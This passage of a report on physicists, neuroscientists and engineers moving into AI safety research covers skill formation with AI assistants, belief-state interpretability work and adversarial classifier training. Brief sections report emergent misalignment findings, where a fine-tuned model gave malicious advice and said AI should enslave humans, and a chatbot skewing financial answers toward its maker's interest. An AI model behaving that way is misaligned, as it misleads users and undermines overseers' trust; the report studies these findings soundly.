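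People who want to work as engineers at a large AI company may need even longer. Nanda says his curriculum is often good enough for academic labs, but most industry labs expect much stronger engineering skills because hundreds of researchers share one large codebase. A senior software engineer may already have those skills, but a physicist who has only written code for her own analyses could take longer to learn them than everything else on the list.

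### Judging other people's projects

Nobody has measured how long it takes to learn deep learning either, but the people who describe it talk about years of apprenticeship. Gleave distinguishes being able to build a working model from being able to come up with good ideas and design experiments. He says the second skill tends to take a long time to learn and involves working with experienced researchers in a doctoral programme or an industrial lab. He expects it to be easier for people who have done research in another science.

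Switchers learn research taste, and they also learn in detail how experiments on neural networks can give misleading results. This detailed knowledge is part of deep learning, but an introductory course can cover only some of it. For instance, when researchers record a model's internal activity, they usually discard the first token (a word or piece of a word) because its values are often abnormally large. When they add a vector to a model's activity to change its behaviour, the result depends heavily on how strongly they apply it, so testing only one strength can make a good method look useless. A model that receives its prompts in the wrong chat format may perform only slightly worse, so the researcher can collect corrupted data without noticing.

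A physicist could learn any one of these facts in a minute. But a supervisor has to think of the right one, out of a great many, when a junior colleague presents a surprising graph. Even a sceptical supervisor won't know which to check until she has made, or watched others make, many of the same mistakes.

A switcher can learn from mistakes faster by supervising than by working alone, since a lead with six junior researchers sees what goes wrong in six projects at once. This is a reason to have switchers supervise early, alongside someone who already knows the pitfalls. Two or three years of full-time work is an optimistic guess for an experienced scientist, since even Nanda's unusually fast rise took about four.

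### Whether AI assistants shorten the time

Ziegler wrote his algorithms in 2018, before AI assistants could write them. By 2025, Nanda thought it was a mistake to do interpretability without making language models a core part of coding. He was struck by how much his MATS fellows had improved over six months, and attributed a good part of the improvement to better models. But he was describing what the fellows could do with an assistant, and some may have produced more without learning any faster.

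In ARENA's surveys, participants in the sixth programme estimated that learning the material on transformers and interpretability on their own would have taken them 3.5 weeks. The estimate fell to 3.2 weeks in the seventh programme and 2.4 in the eighth. Better AI assistants could explain the fall, but the eighth group also included more doctoral researchers, who may be better at studying alone.

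There is good evidence that AI coding assistants can help people finish programming tasks sooner. In a controlled experiment for *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a simple web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot took 55.8% less time by the study's measure. Peng and colleagues thought this was promising for people moving into software careers, but they did not report what anyone had learned.

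AI also lets people attempt work they couldn't do before. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described taking on such work. Some had probably learned to do it themselves, while others might be unable to do it without AI. Based on the survey, Choudhuri warns that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own output, so developers who may be new to the subject have to judge it.

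The most relevant trial is an Anthropic study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which measured speed and understanding separately. The 52 participants were programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could produce a full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, that tested their understanding of the concepts behind the tasks and their ability to read code and find faults in it.

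The programmers with AI took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But those with AI learned less, averaging 50% on a quiz compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic. The gap in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the true gap may be slightly smaller than those averages suggest. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults, probably because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

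In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster, but mainly because the others were struggling with Python syntax unrelated to Trio. After Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints, most of the speed advantage disappeared in the main study. This suggests that the assistant saves time on syntax. A neuroscientist who knows MATLAB better than Python could reasonably let an assistant handle the syntax, since she isn't trying to learn much from it.

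The people with AI also used it in different ways. Four had it write everything, finished in an average of 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Another four kept asking it to find and fix their mistakes, and they were the slowest group, at 31 minutes, with the lowest score, 24%. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about the same as people without AI. Two had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they scored 86%. The groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the better learners may have been the ones who asked better questions.

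Experience didn't seem to help, since participants who had been coding for at least seven years also scored lower on average if they had access to AI. They made up more than half of the group, although Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior. A senior engineer can't assume that she will learn a new subject while an assistant does the work.

The trial doesn't show that AI slows a motivated learner over several months. Participants were told to work as fast as they could and were paid the same $150 however well they understood the library. They took the quiz immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted. The trial also used GPT-4o, which was an old model by 2026. Shen and Tamkin suspect that people would learn even less from newer assistants that do more of the work unprompted, because they would skip the thinking that goes into composing a question.

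*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't enforce limits on AI help, so a user who has AI do the exercises can submit the same work as one who practises with its help and learns from it. Yao also looked at who entered two international competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns were consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who had used AI to practise and excluding those who had used it to avoid practising. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and competitive programmers are an unusual group.

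AI assistants probably shorten the time until a switcher can run a standard experiment, because she no longer needs to know how to write all the code. For the same reason, a working experiment is weaker evidence than it was in 2018 that the person who ran it understands it. An organisation considering her as a lead could test her understanding by asking her to find the fault in a failed training run without an AI assistant.

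## What physicists and neuroscientists bring, and where their habits mislead them

Physicists learn to simplify a system until they can calculate what it will do, then check the calculation against an experiment. Neuroscientists learn to record the activity of a network of cells and work out what it represents. They also learn to design simple tasks that isolate one ability. Interpretability researchers need both sets of skills. But a physicist can simplify away the thing she set out to explain, and a neuroscientist can find striking patterns in a network's activity without learning how the network works.

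Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a physicist, combined their training at Simplex, an AI safety research organisation they founded in 2024. Other researchers have since tested Shai and Riechers's work on harder cases, with mixed results.

### Two academics who were sceptical at first

According to MATS, Shai has a doctorate from Caltech and spent more than ten years studying how brains produce intelligent behaviour, most recently at Stanford. In *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Filan (2024) interviewed both founders about how they changed field. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Shai was training rats to study how expectations affect the visual cortex. He had assumed that intelligence depended on details such as the complicated branches of real neurons and recurrence, in which activity loops back through the same cells. Transformers pass activity forward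 through their layers without such loops, so ChatGPT's abilities shocked him.

Riechers wrote his doctorate on computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how well anyone can predict a random or chaotic process. He then spent five years as a research fellow at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, according to MATS. Around 2016, he and his colleagues thought neural networks were "unprincipled", because engineers seemed to cram data into them without knowing what they were doing.

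Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who later became a co-author, contacted Riechers unprompted to argue that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers replied that it wouldn't help, because the theory was about systems that change over time and he understood these networks to be purely feed-forward. Shai had read about computational mechanics years earlier and loved it, but he had the same objection. Both changed their minds when they thought about how a network's predictions develop from one word of a text to the next.

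Riechers knew the right theory and Shai knew how to study networks, but their expertise held them back at first because both had firm ideas about which networks the theory could describe.

### A process with three hidden states

Computational mechanics studies what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) applied this question to transformers in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They used hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and produce a visible symbol at each move.

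Their simplest example prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three hidden states: "zero", when it is about to print 0; "one", when it is about to print 1; and "random", when it is about to print either digit with equal probability. An observer who knows these rules but starts watching at an arbitrary moment can't tell which state the process is in, and can only give each state a probability. This list of probabilities is called a belief state, a term that doesn't imply that a network is aware of anything.

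If η is the current belief state and *T*ₓ contains the chances of printing digit *x* while moving from each state to each other state, then the new belief state is

η′ = η*T*ₓ / (the sum of the entries of η*T*ₓ).

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees a 1. The "zero" state never prints a 1, the "one" state always does, and the "random" state does half the time, so their weights are 0, 1/3 and 1/6. The process then moves from "one" to "random" or from "random" to "zero". After rescaling, the observer gives a probability of 2/3 to "random" and 1/3 to "zero". If the next digit is a 0, the same calculation gives 1/2 to "zero" and 1/2 to "one".

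The table compares three observers who have seen different digits.

| Digits seen | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance of a 1 after one more 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

All three give the same prediction for the next digit, but if that digit is a 0, they give very different predictions for the one after it. A network trained only to predict the next token therefore benefits from preserving distinctions that don't affect the next token but will affect later ones.

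Each belief state is a point in a triangle because its three probabilities add up to 1. The corners represent certainty. This process reaches only a few points. A less orderly process called Mess3 has three states and prints three letters. Its belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

### Looking for the fractal

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on text from Mess3. They recorded its residual stream, the 64 numbers that carry information from layer to layer at each position in the text. They used linear regression to look for a plane in that 64-dimensional space that matched the predicted triangle, and found one that contained the fractal.

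With 64 dimensions, a researcher might find almost any shape by accident. Shai and colleagues therefore fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and checked that the fractal still appeared in the other 80%. They also shuffled the belief states, so that each input had the wrong one, and the picture collapsed to a point. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the network's design alone didn't produce it. Neuroscientists use similar checks when they decode what an animal sees from recordings of its brain. The team also knew from physics, in advance, which shape to look for.

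The fractal is less conclusive than it seems, though. In Mess3, unlike the three-state example, every belief state gives a different prediction for the next token, so a network that stored only those predictions would contain the same fractal, perhaps stretched. Stronger evidence that the network represents belief states came from a second process, which generates two random bits, then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well, with an R² of 0.31. The information was spread over several layers, and the team found it only by combining them.

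These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, whereas a language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. The team also didn't test whether the network used belief states to make its predictions, or how it updated them.

### Predictions about small networks

Much of the later work took the physicist's approach of deriving a number or shape from the theory and checking whether a trained network had it.

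It was unclear how a transformer could calculate belief states, because each belief state depends on the one before it, while attention adds up a separate contribution from each earlier token. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out what belief updating looks like under this restriction in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. The constrained update starts with the belief state before any tokens are seen, then adds a correction for each token as if it were the only one.

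In the three-state process, this shortcut gives the right answer after 0, 1. After 1, 0 it gives 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, which can't be probabilities, so something else has to correct the result. In a one-layer network trained on Mess3, the activity just after attention formed a fractal much like the one the shortcut predicts, and the next component reshaped it into the correct one. For one version of Mess3, the theory also implied that attention should fall to 55% of its previous value with each step back in the text, and the trained network's attention fell at close to that rate. In a progress report, Simplex (2025) says the theory predicts the activity just after attention well but not perfectly.

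Language must have far more hidden states than any network has dimensions, so it was also unclear where a network would put all these probabilities. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five independent processes, combining their outputs at each step into a single token, which hid the separate processes. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 5 × 2 = 10. The network's activity settled into about 10 dimensions, and networks with room for all 242 behaved similarly. When the processes weren't quite independent, the networks still began by tracking them separately, even though this made their predictions worse, and used more dimensions only later in training.

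Simplex's report also describes networks trained on tosses from 29 coins with different biases. Suppose a network sees tosses of the fair coin but is not told which coin it is. Before the first toss, the best prediction is 50% heads. After one head, the coin is more likely to be biased towards heads, and the best prediction for the next toss rises to about 66%. Since the coin is fair, the expected error rises from 1 bit to about 1.07 bits. The network's predictions should therefore get worse at first as it sees more tosses, and Simplex found that they did.

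*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to two processes that influence each other. A small transformer represented belief states for both almost perfectly. Riechers told Filan in 2024 that the theory needed much more development before it could deal with interacting agents. Alignment researchers will eventually need a theory that can, because the AI systems they worry about both predict text and act on the world.

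### Larger models and ordinary text

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved from toy networks to six openly available language models not trained on such processes. They gave the language models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. After enough letters, a linear probe could recover the belief states from the language models' activity, with R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

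They also changed the models' activity to match the belief state that a different sequence would have produced. The models' predictions shifted towards what that belief state implied, but inserting a random belief state didn't have this effect. This addresses one of the gaps in the 2024 paper, because it suggests the models use something in this part of their activity.

But Balcells and colleagues chose processes with distinctive geometry and little randomness. The effect of the changes might also have come from next-token predictions, which are part of any belief state. The team couldn't establish whether the rest of the belief state affected later predictions. The models also weren't especially good predictors. For a typical process, the model they studied most closely did about as well as a method that looks only at the last four or so letters.

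Ordinary text is harder still, because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a known one. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea pushed its activity in one of eight directions. Each direction lasted about 20 tokens on average, then changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A small transformer trained on the text tracked the probabilities of the eight directions with an R² of 0.49. Another transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the current direction, and only about 0.08 came from learning how the direction changes.

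In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for naturally occurring belief states in Google's Gemma-2-9B as it processed web text. He found 13 groups of features whose activity seemed to form a triangle or a similar shape. If such a group encodes a mixture of possibilities, a point's position in the shape should predict the next token better than any single feature. Five of the 13 passed at least one version of this test. Only one of those five also did well when he pushed the model's activity towards a corner and checked whether its writing changed as expected. That group seemed to distinguish first, second and third person, but it failed the prediction test in the middle of the shape, where mixtures should matter most. Levinson, whose work Simplex supported, calls the evidence preliminary.

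The theory describes the best possible predictor of the process that generated the training data. A more basic limit for alignment is that, as *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out, it doesn't predict how a network will generalise to sequences it never saw in training. This matters because alignment researchers worry a good deal about what AI systems will do in unfamiliar situations. Simplex expects behaviour in those situations to depend on the network's design as well as its data, and wants to study how.

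Shai and Riechers have clearly opened a productive line of research, but it is much less clear how far it will help make a capable AI system safe. Much of the favourable evidence comes from Simplex or its collaborators.

### The network that physicists can solve

A gas contains too many molecules to track, but their number makes its pressure easy to predict. Neural networks also become simpler when each layer has a huge number of units. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) showed that, with a standard scaling of the weights, an infinitely wide network learns according to equations that researchers can solve. This looks like an ideal starting point to a physicist new to the field.

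Suppose a network has one hidden layer of *n* units, and its output is the sum of the units' contributions divided by √*n*. With 10,000 units, each contribution is divided by 100, so training can change the output by 1 by changing each unit by about 1/100 (10,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1). With a million units, each changes by only about 1/1,000. As the network grows, training can still change the output by the same amount, while the change in each hidden unit shrinks towards zero.

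The weights θ therefore stay so close to their random starting values θ₀ that a straight-line approximation becomes exact in the limit:

*f*(*x*; θ) ≈ *f*(*x*; θ₀) + ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

A training step on one example changes the output for another by an amount that depends on the "kernel", *K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀) · ∇*f*(*x*′; θ₀). The kernel stays fixed throughout training, so the network's errors split into independent patterns that each shrink at their own steady rate, like the separate tones of a struck bell. Physicists have solved many problems of this kind.

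In the kernel limit, a network's hidden units respond to each input after training just as they did before it, so researchers say it learns no features. The limit therefore can't explain when a model began to represent a user's intentions, or which part of it represents them. The fractal that sharpened as Shai's transformer learned couldn't have sharpened in such a network. The kernel limit helps explain why very wide networks can fit their training data so reliably, but interpretability researchers mostly ask about features.

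Later theory restored feature learning. If the network divides its output by *n* instead of √*n*, and training takes correspondingly larger steps, each unit must change by about 1, since 10,000 × 1/10,000 × 1 = 1. Several groups worked this out around 2018 for networks with one hidden layer. Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended the idea to deeper networks in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2021). They tested it on a method that learns to represent words as lists of numbers. The representations of American cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit, but in the new limit the cities separated from the states.

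Two physicists, Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida, took another route in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), written in collaboration with the mathematician Boris Hanin. They kept the network's width finite and calculated corrections to the infinite-width case, as physicists do when particles interact weakly. The corrections grow with the ratio of the network's depth to its width, and they allow features to change during training.

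Neither approach shows what a particular language model's features mean, and the equations are harder to solve than those of the kernel limit. A physicist who didn't know this history might spend a year proving correct theorems about a network that can't have the property her team wants to study. Her new colleagues could probably warn her in five minutes if she told them which limit she was using.

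### From rats to microprocessors

Shai told Filan how he would adapt his work with rats to study abstraction in transformers. A neuroscientist finds the simplest task that requires some ability, trains a rat to do it, and records what happens in its brain. Shai proposed training a transformer on two hidden processes with the same structure, one printing As and Bs and the other Xs and Ys. The network could predict both perfectly without representing what they have in common. To find out whether it did represent this, a researcher would test it on sequences that mix the two alphabets, which were absent from its training data. If it still predicted well, it must have learned the shared structure, and Shai expected the belief states of the two processes to line up inside the network.

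Shai was describing a plan, but it shows a useful skill. His task has a right answer and a prediction about what a recording should show. Many people would instead ask a language model to explain an analogy and then argue about whether it understood.

Neuroscientists' methods for analysing recordings are less reliable. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried several of them on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check the methods' results against that knowledge.

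In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording studied a simulated chip that ran three video games. They removed its transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study brain damage. More than 1,500 of the removals had no effect on any game, and more than 1,500 others stopped all three. Some of the rest stopped only one game. Those transistors carried out simple operations, such as adding digits, that aren't specific to any game, but a neuroscientist might have concluded that some of them were dedicated to Donkey Kong.

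Other methods gave results like those in neuroscience journals. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though this revealed little about what those transistors did. Averaging activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms like those in brain recordings. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found interesting structure in the data but didn't explain how the chip processes information.

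An interpretability researcher can record and alter every unit of a neural network, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain. But that access alone doesn't guarantee understanding. Jonas and Kording had the same access to a simulated chip and still couldn't recover its design with standard neuroscience methods.

Full access helps most when a researcher already has a specific idea to test. If she suspects that a certain group of transistors stores a number, she could write a different number there, predict what the chip should do next, and check. This is a much stricter test than removing a transistor and watching a game crash. Similarly, Balcells and colleagues inserted a particular belief state into a language model and predicted how its output would change. They could also rerun the model on the same text with only that change, whereas a neuroscientist can't replay a moment of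 a rat's life.

Damaging part of a network can give misleading evidence about what that part does. When researchers changed belief states in the early layers, later layers often seemed to undo the change and restore the original prediction. A neuroscientist who altered only an early layer and saw no effect might wrongly conclude that the layer had nothing to do with the prediction.

The habit of asking what a single cell responds to also carries over badly to interpretability. Many interpretability researchers think networks represent more features than they have neurons, so each feature is spread across many neurons and each neuron contributes to many features. Asking what one neuron responds to may therefore give an answer as misleading as the Donkey Kong transistors. Neuroscientists used to analysing whole populations of cells have less to unlearn.

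### Who was mid-career, and who is missing

Shai and Riechers were both established researchers when they moved, though neither had a permanent academic post.

| | Adam Shai | Paul Riechers |
|---|---|---|
| Last post in the old field | Neuroscience postdoc, which he was finishing in 2023 | Research fellow in Singapore for five years |
| First major paper on neural networks | May 2024 | May 2024 |
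| First leading role in AI safety | Co-founder of Simplex, 2024 | Co-founder of Simplex, 2024 |

Riechers meets this report's threshold of about five years' work after training. Shai probably does too, although his ten years in neuroscience include his doctorate. Both are closer to the physics postdocs John Wentworth wants to recruit than to professors with large labs. Riechers was about to take a job in Spain that would have led to tenure.

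Other well-known researchers from these fields switched at different career stages. Steven Byrnes worked for years as a physicist, including in industry, before he turned to alignment full time, so he also counts as mid-career. Adam Jermyn was a postdoctoral researcher in astrophysics before he joined Anthropic, so he is a borderline case. Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, came from a doctorate in theoretical neuroscience and had much less of an earlier career, so his success is better evidence about neuroscience as training than about seniority.

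Shai and Riechers began talking about neural networks in late 2023 and were running an organisation within about a year, far less than the two or three years an experienced scientist might need to become a reliable judge of other people's alignment projects. They moved this quickly partly because they founded their own organisation, so no employer had to decide whether they were ready. They also chose a question that Riechers had, in effect, been preparing to answer since his doctorate. This gave them an unusual advantage over insiders, but it may not have prepared them to judge projects unrelated to computational mechanics.

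Shai and Riechers had help with what they didn't know. Shai explained the details of transformers to Riechers. Riechers then spent early 2024 as a MATS fellow among people who understood machine learning better than he did, and Shai was an affiliate of PIBBSS. Funders have since backed them heavily. Their organisation, Simplex, is funded by the Astera Institute, whose *AI safety* page describes it as Astera's largest effort to make AI safer through a better understanding of intelligence.

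People have heard of Shai and Riechers because their idea worked well enough to attract co-authors, money and an interviewer. If another fifty physicists and neuroscientists had spent a year on ideas that failed and then gone back to their old fields, the public record would look much the same. Nobody seems to have counted the people who left this way. Even Shai and Riechers's success depended on luck, because Riechers might be a professor in Spain if Gietelink Oldenziel hadn't written to him.

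## What software engineers bring, and how AI agents change its value

Research code usually begins as one person's script and causes little trouble until six people depend on it and each of them changes something. If one of them corrects a mistake in how the code formats prompts, the team can no longer compare results from before and after the fix. They may never find out unless somebody recorded which version of the code produced each graph.

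A senior software engineer makes the code save its version and settings with every result, and writes tests that run whenever someone changes it. She asks colleagues to show her a design before they spend three weeks building it. She can also find her way around a codebase too large for anyone to read in full, and divide the work so that a dozen people can change the code at once.

Employers in the field want these skills. BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* draws on conversations with more than ten hiring managers. The lead engineer it describes as an example makes good decisions about the architecture of databases, machine learning pipelines and large codebases, has worked somewhere demanding such as a big technology company, and can help a junior colleague fix a difficult bug. Someone could gain all of this experience without doing alignment research, though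 the managers also wanted people who care deeply about AI risk.

The organisations that John Teichman interviewed for MATS in late 2025 also said that engineers from industry may have to adjust how they write code to how long it will be used. Careful design is worthwhile for a tool that the team will use for two years, but not for an experiment that will run once, because the question may no longer be interesting by the time the engineer finishes.

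### Research and implementation in AI companies

Teichman's interviews also showed that the leading AI companies treat safety research and implementation as separate jobs. Researchers test new approaches, and implementation staff build the successful ones into the models that customers use.

Suppose researchers show on a test model that a training method stops the model from agreeing with users' mistakes. The implementation team then has to add the method to the next commercial model without making that model worse at writing code, following instructions or getting facts right, while other teams change the same model for other reasons. According to MATS, nobody can study this work outside AI companies, and the work requires senior engineering skills that people usually develop over years in industry.

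Seniority therefore seems to carry over well here, but outsiders have trouble getting these jobs. The companies rely heavily on engineers they already employ, who know their systems and standards. A Google engineer who has read little about alignment could have a better chance of getting such a job there than a well-read engineer who has just finished a fellowship. An outsider might do better to take an ordinary engineering job at an AI company and move to alignment later, though Teichman gives no figures for how often this works. The outsider would also spend a year or two helping to build the systems whose risks drew them to the field.

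Someone who leads implementation works on questions that other people chose, but she learns which safety methods still work in a model that also has to do everything else. Few outside researchers can learn this. The division between choosing questions and leading implementation may be fairly new, since Andy Jones described no such strict separation at Anthropic in 2021.

### A classifier that must never fail

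Daniel Ziegler, who prepared for his job at OpenAI in six weeks, later led a project that shows where engineers' habits can mislead them. *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022) introduces him as the lead of the adversarial training team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to develop a technique for situations in which a single failure could be catastrophic. The team practised on a harmless task. A language model continued stories, and a classifier had to reject every continuation in which somebody got hurt. People searched for passages that fooled the classifier, some of them using a purpose-built tool, and the team trained the classifier on what they found. According to Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*,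 the team originally aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through, but they fell short.

A program that has to reject negative numbers is simpler to check. Its specification is exact, and an engineer can test −1, 0 and 1, then read the line of code that makes the comparison and see that it covers every other number too. A classifier for injuries in stories has no such line, and even its specification is vague, since someone has to decide whether to count a bruise, or a death that the story only implies.

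The team can still count failures, but showing that failures are rare takes many tests. If the classifier fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes *n* random tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 inputs, the team needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For one failure in a million, they need about three million tests. The result also applies only to inputs like the ones they tested. Training against human attackers goes beyond random tests, but if the attacks are too weak, the classifier may learn to resist only those attacks.

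Commercial chatbots have the same problem. Owain Evans's research found that Claude gave a lower probability of the AI investment bubble bursting if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with him. Mentioning Google or OpenAI didn't have this effect. An engineer could write thousands of sensible chatbot tests without thinking to check for this.

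An engineer might also fix the wrong failures. If the injury classifier failed because it couldn't recognize that a passage described an injury, the problem was a lack of ability. Alignment researchers worry more about a system that interprets its input correctly and still does the wrong thing. An engineer working from a list of bugs would treat both failures alike. A much bigger model would probably have removed many of the bugs without helping the team learn much about the second kind of failure.

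Engineers also build their reputations by finishing things. A team that releases a spam filter catching 99% of spam has done its job. But if the aim is "never", a classifier that catches nearly every injury still falls short, and the lead has to decide whether another three months of improvements would teach anyone anything. Redwood Research later added a note to *High-Stakes Alignment via Adversarial Training*, its first report on the project, saying that the tone had been "overly positive" given the fairly weak results. Scientists overstate their results too, so this is poor evidence that engineering habits were to blame, and Redwood deserves credit for correcting itself in public.

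### Six people who moved from engineering

Nate Soares went from working at Google to running MIRI in about 18 months. In *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI executive director Nate Soares*, a forum post from June 2015, he says that he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, while he was at Google, and that MIRI soon offered him a job. In the year or so before he took over, he wrote a dozen papers, half of them as primary author. MIRI's *Nate Soares* also credits him as the primary author of its 2015 technical research agenda.

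Soares, an engineer, had therefore set a research agenda and taken charge of MIRI within two years. But he says this was his first professional leadership role, so he can't have got it through experience of running engineering teams. MIRI lists his earlier employers without dates, and it is unclear whether he had worked for five years before joining. MIRI later largely gave up on its theoretical programme, so his quick rise doesn't show that he had chosen the right problems.

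Buck Shlegeris, who now runs Redwood, has a computer science degree and worked at MIRI before he began empirical alignment research at Redwood in mid-2021, according to Redwood Research's *Buck Shlegeris*. By late 2019 he was splitting his time at MIRI between technical work and recruitment, including interviewing engineers. Ziegler left a doctorate unfinished, then took about four years to go from his first engineering job in alignment to leading a team. Neither man is a good example of a mid-career switcher, because much of their development as researchers happened inside the field.

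Jan Betley is a much better example. He worked as a software developer for over a decade before moving to AI safety in 2023. According to MATS's *Jan Betley*, he went through ARENA and the Astra Fellowship. He is now a researcher at Truthful AI, a nonprofit.

Betley helped make a discovery that depended on following up a surprise. Betley, Tan and colleagues call the discovery coincidental in *Emergent Misalignment*. They had trained GPT-4o to write insecure code for an earlier project. When they asked the model whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no, and it then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. In a later paper, Betley, Warncke and colleagues report that such models can give malicious advice or claim that AI should enslave humans. A developer with a deadline might have noted the strange answer and returned to the planned work, but Betley and his colleagues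 made it a separate project. They published in 2025, about two years after Betley changed fields.

He is joint first author of the first paper and first author of the second, but Filan (2025) introduces Evans as Truthful AI's research lead. Two other long-serving engineers became researchers. Evan Murphy was a software engineer for 11 years, at Google and startups. In early 2025 he was a technical researcher at UC Berkeley and sat on the board of a Canadian AI safety organisation. A former staff AI engineer who writes as RogerDearnaley took part in MATS in 2025 and PIBBSS in 2026, and is now an independent researcher.

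So the three engineers who clearly switched in mid-career do research, while the three who became leaders learned much of the job inside alignment. Six people whose careers happen to be publicly documented are too few to establish a rule, and Betley has had only three years to become a leader. Experienced engineers who want to lead people may also choose management, as the former developers among MATS's research managers did.

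### Who writes the code now

When Jones appealed for great engineers in 2021, people still wrote almost all the software that alignment experiments needed. AI agents, which can write, run and correct code with little supervision, now do much of this work. Some people conclude that engineers bring a skill the field will soon stop needing. Others think that when code is easy to produce, the judgement of someone who has spent fifteen years deciding what to build becomes more valuable.

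The strongest figures for the first view come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

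Even Anthropic, which sells Claude, says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's best model as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but even a doubling would change what an engineer is worth to a research team.

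Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six for writing code and four for choosing the question and interpreting the results. An engineer who codes twice as fast as her colleagues saves three weeks, or 30% of the project. If agents make coding eight times faster for everyone, it takes less than a week and the project takes 4.75 weeks. Being twice as fast at the remaining coding then saves less than three days, about 8% of the project, while someone who can tell in advance that the question isn't worth asking still saves the full 4.75 weeks.

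Anthropic says its staff take on harder work as they gain experience. New employees do set tasks such as fixing a button, more experienced ones work out for themselves how to investigate problems such as a slow network, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude can now do much of the first two kinds of work, but people are still better at choosing goals. By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged the successes.

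The interviews for MATS support the second view more directly. Senior engineers were far more effective with AI tools than junior ones. They noticed when the AI's design was bad and told it what to change, while juniors often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people who could coordinate AI systems.

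These were interviewees' impressions from the end of 2025, and senior engineers may already have lost part of their advantage. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' at that time, but roughly as good by June 2026. Human review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which should favour experienced reviewers, but the company now has Claude review every change as well. In a retrospective test, this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past failures of Anthropic's website.

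A switcher's experience reviewing software may also not prepare her to catch mistakes specific to language models. If an agent writes a clean, well-tested program that gives a model its prompts in the wrong chat format, a senior engineer new to language models may well approve it, because nothing is wrong with it as software.

### Research without a score

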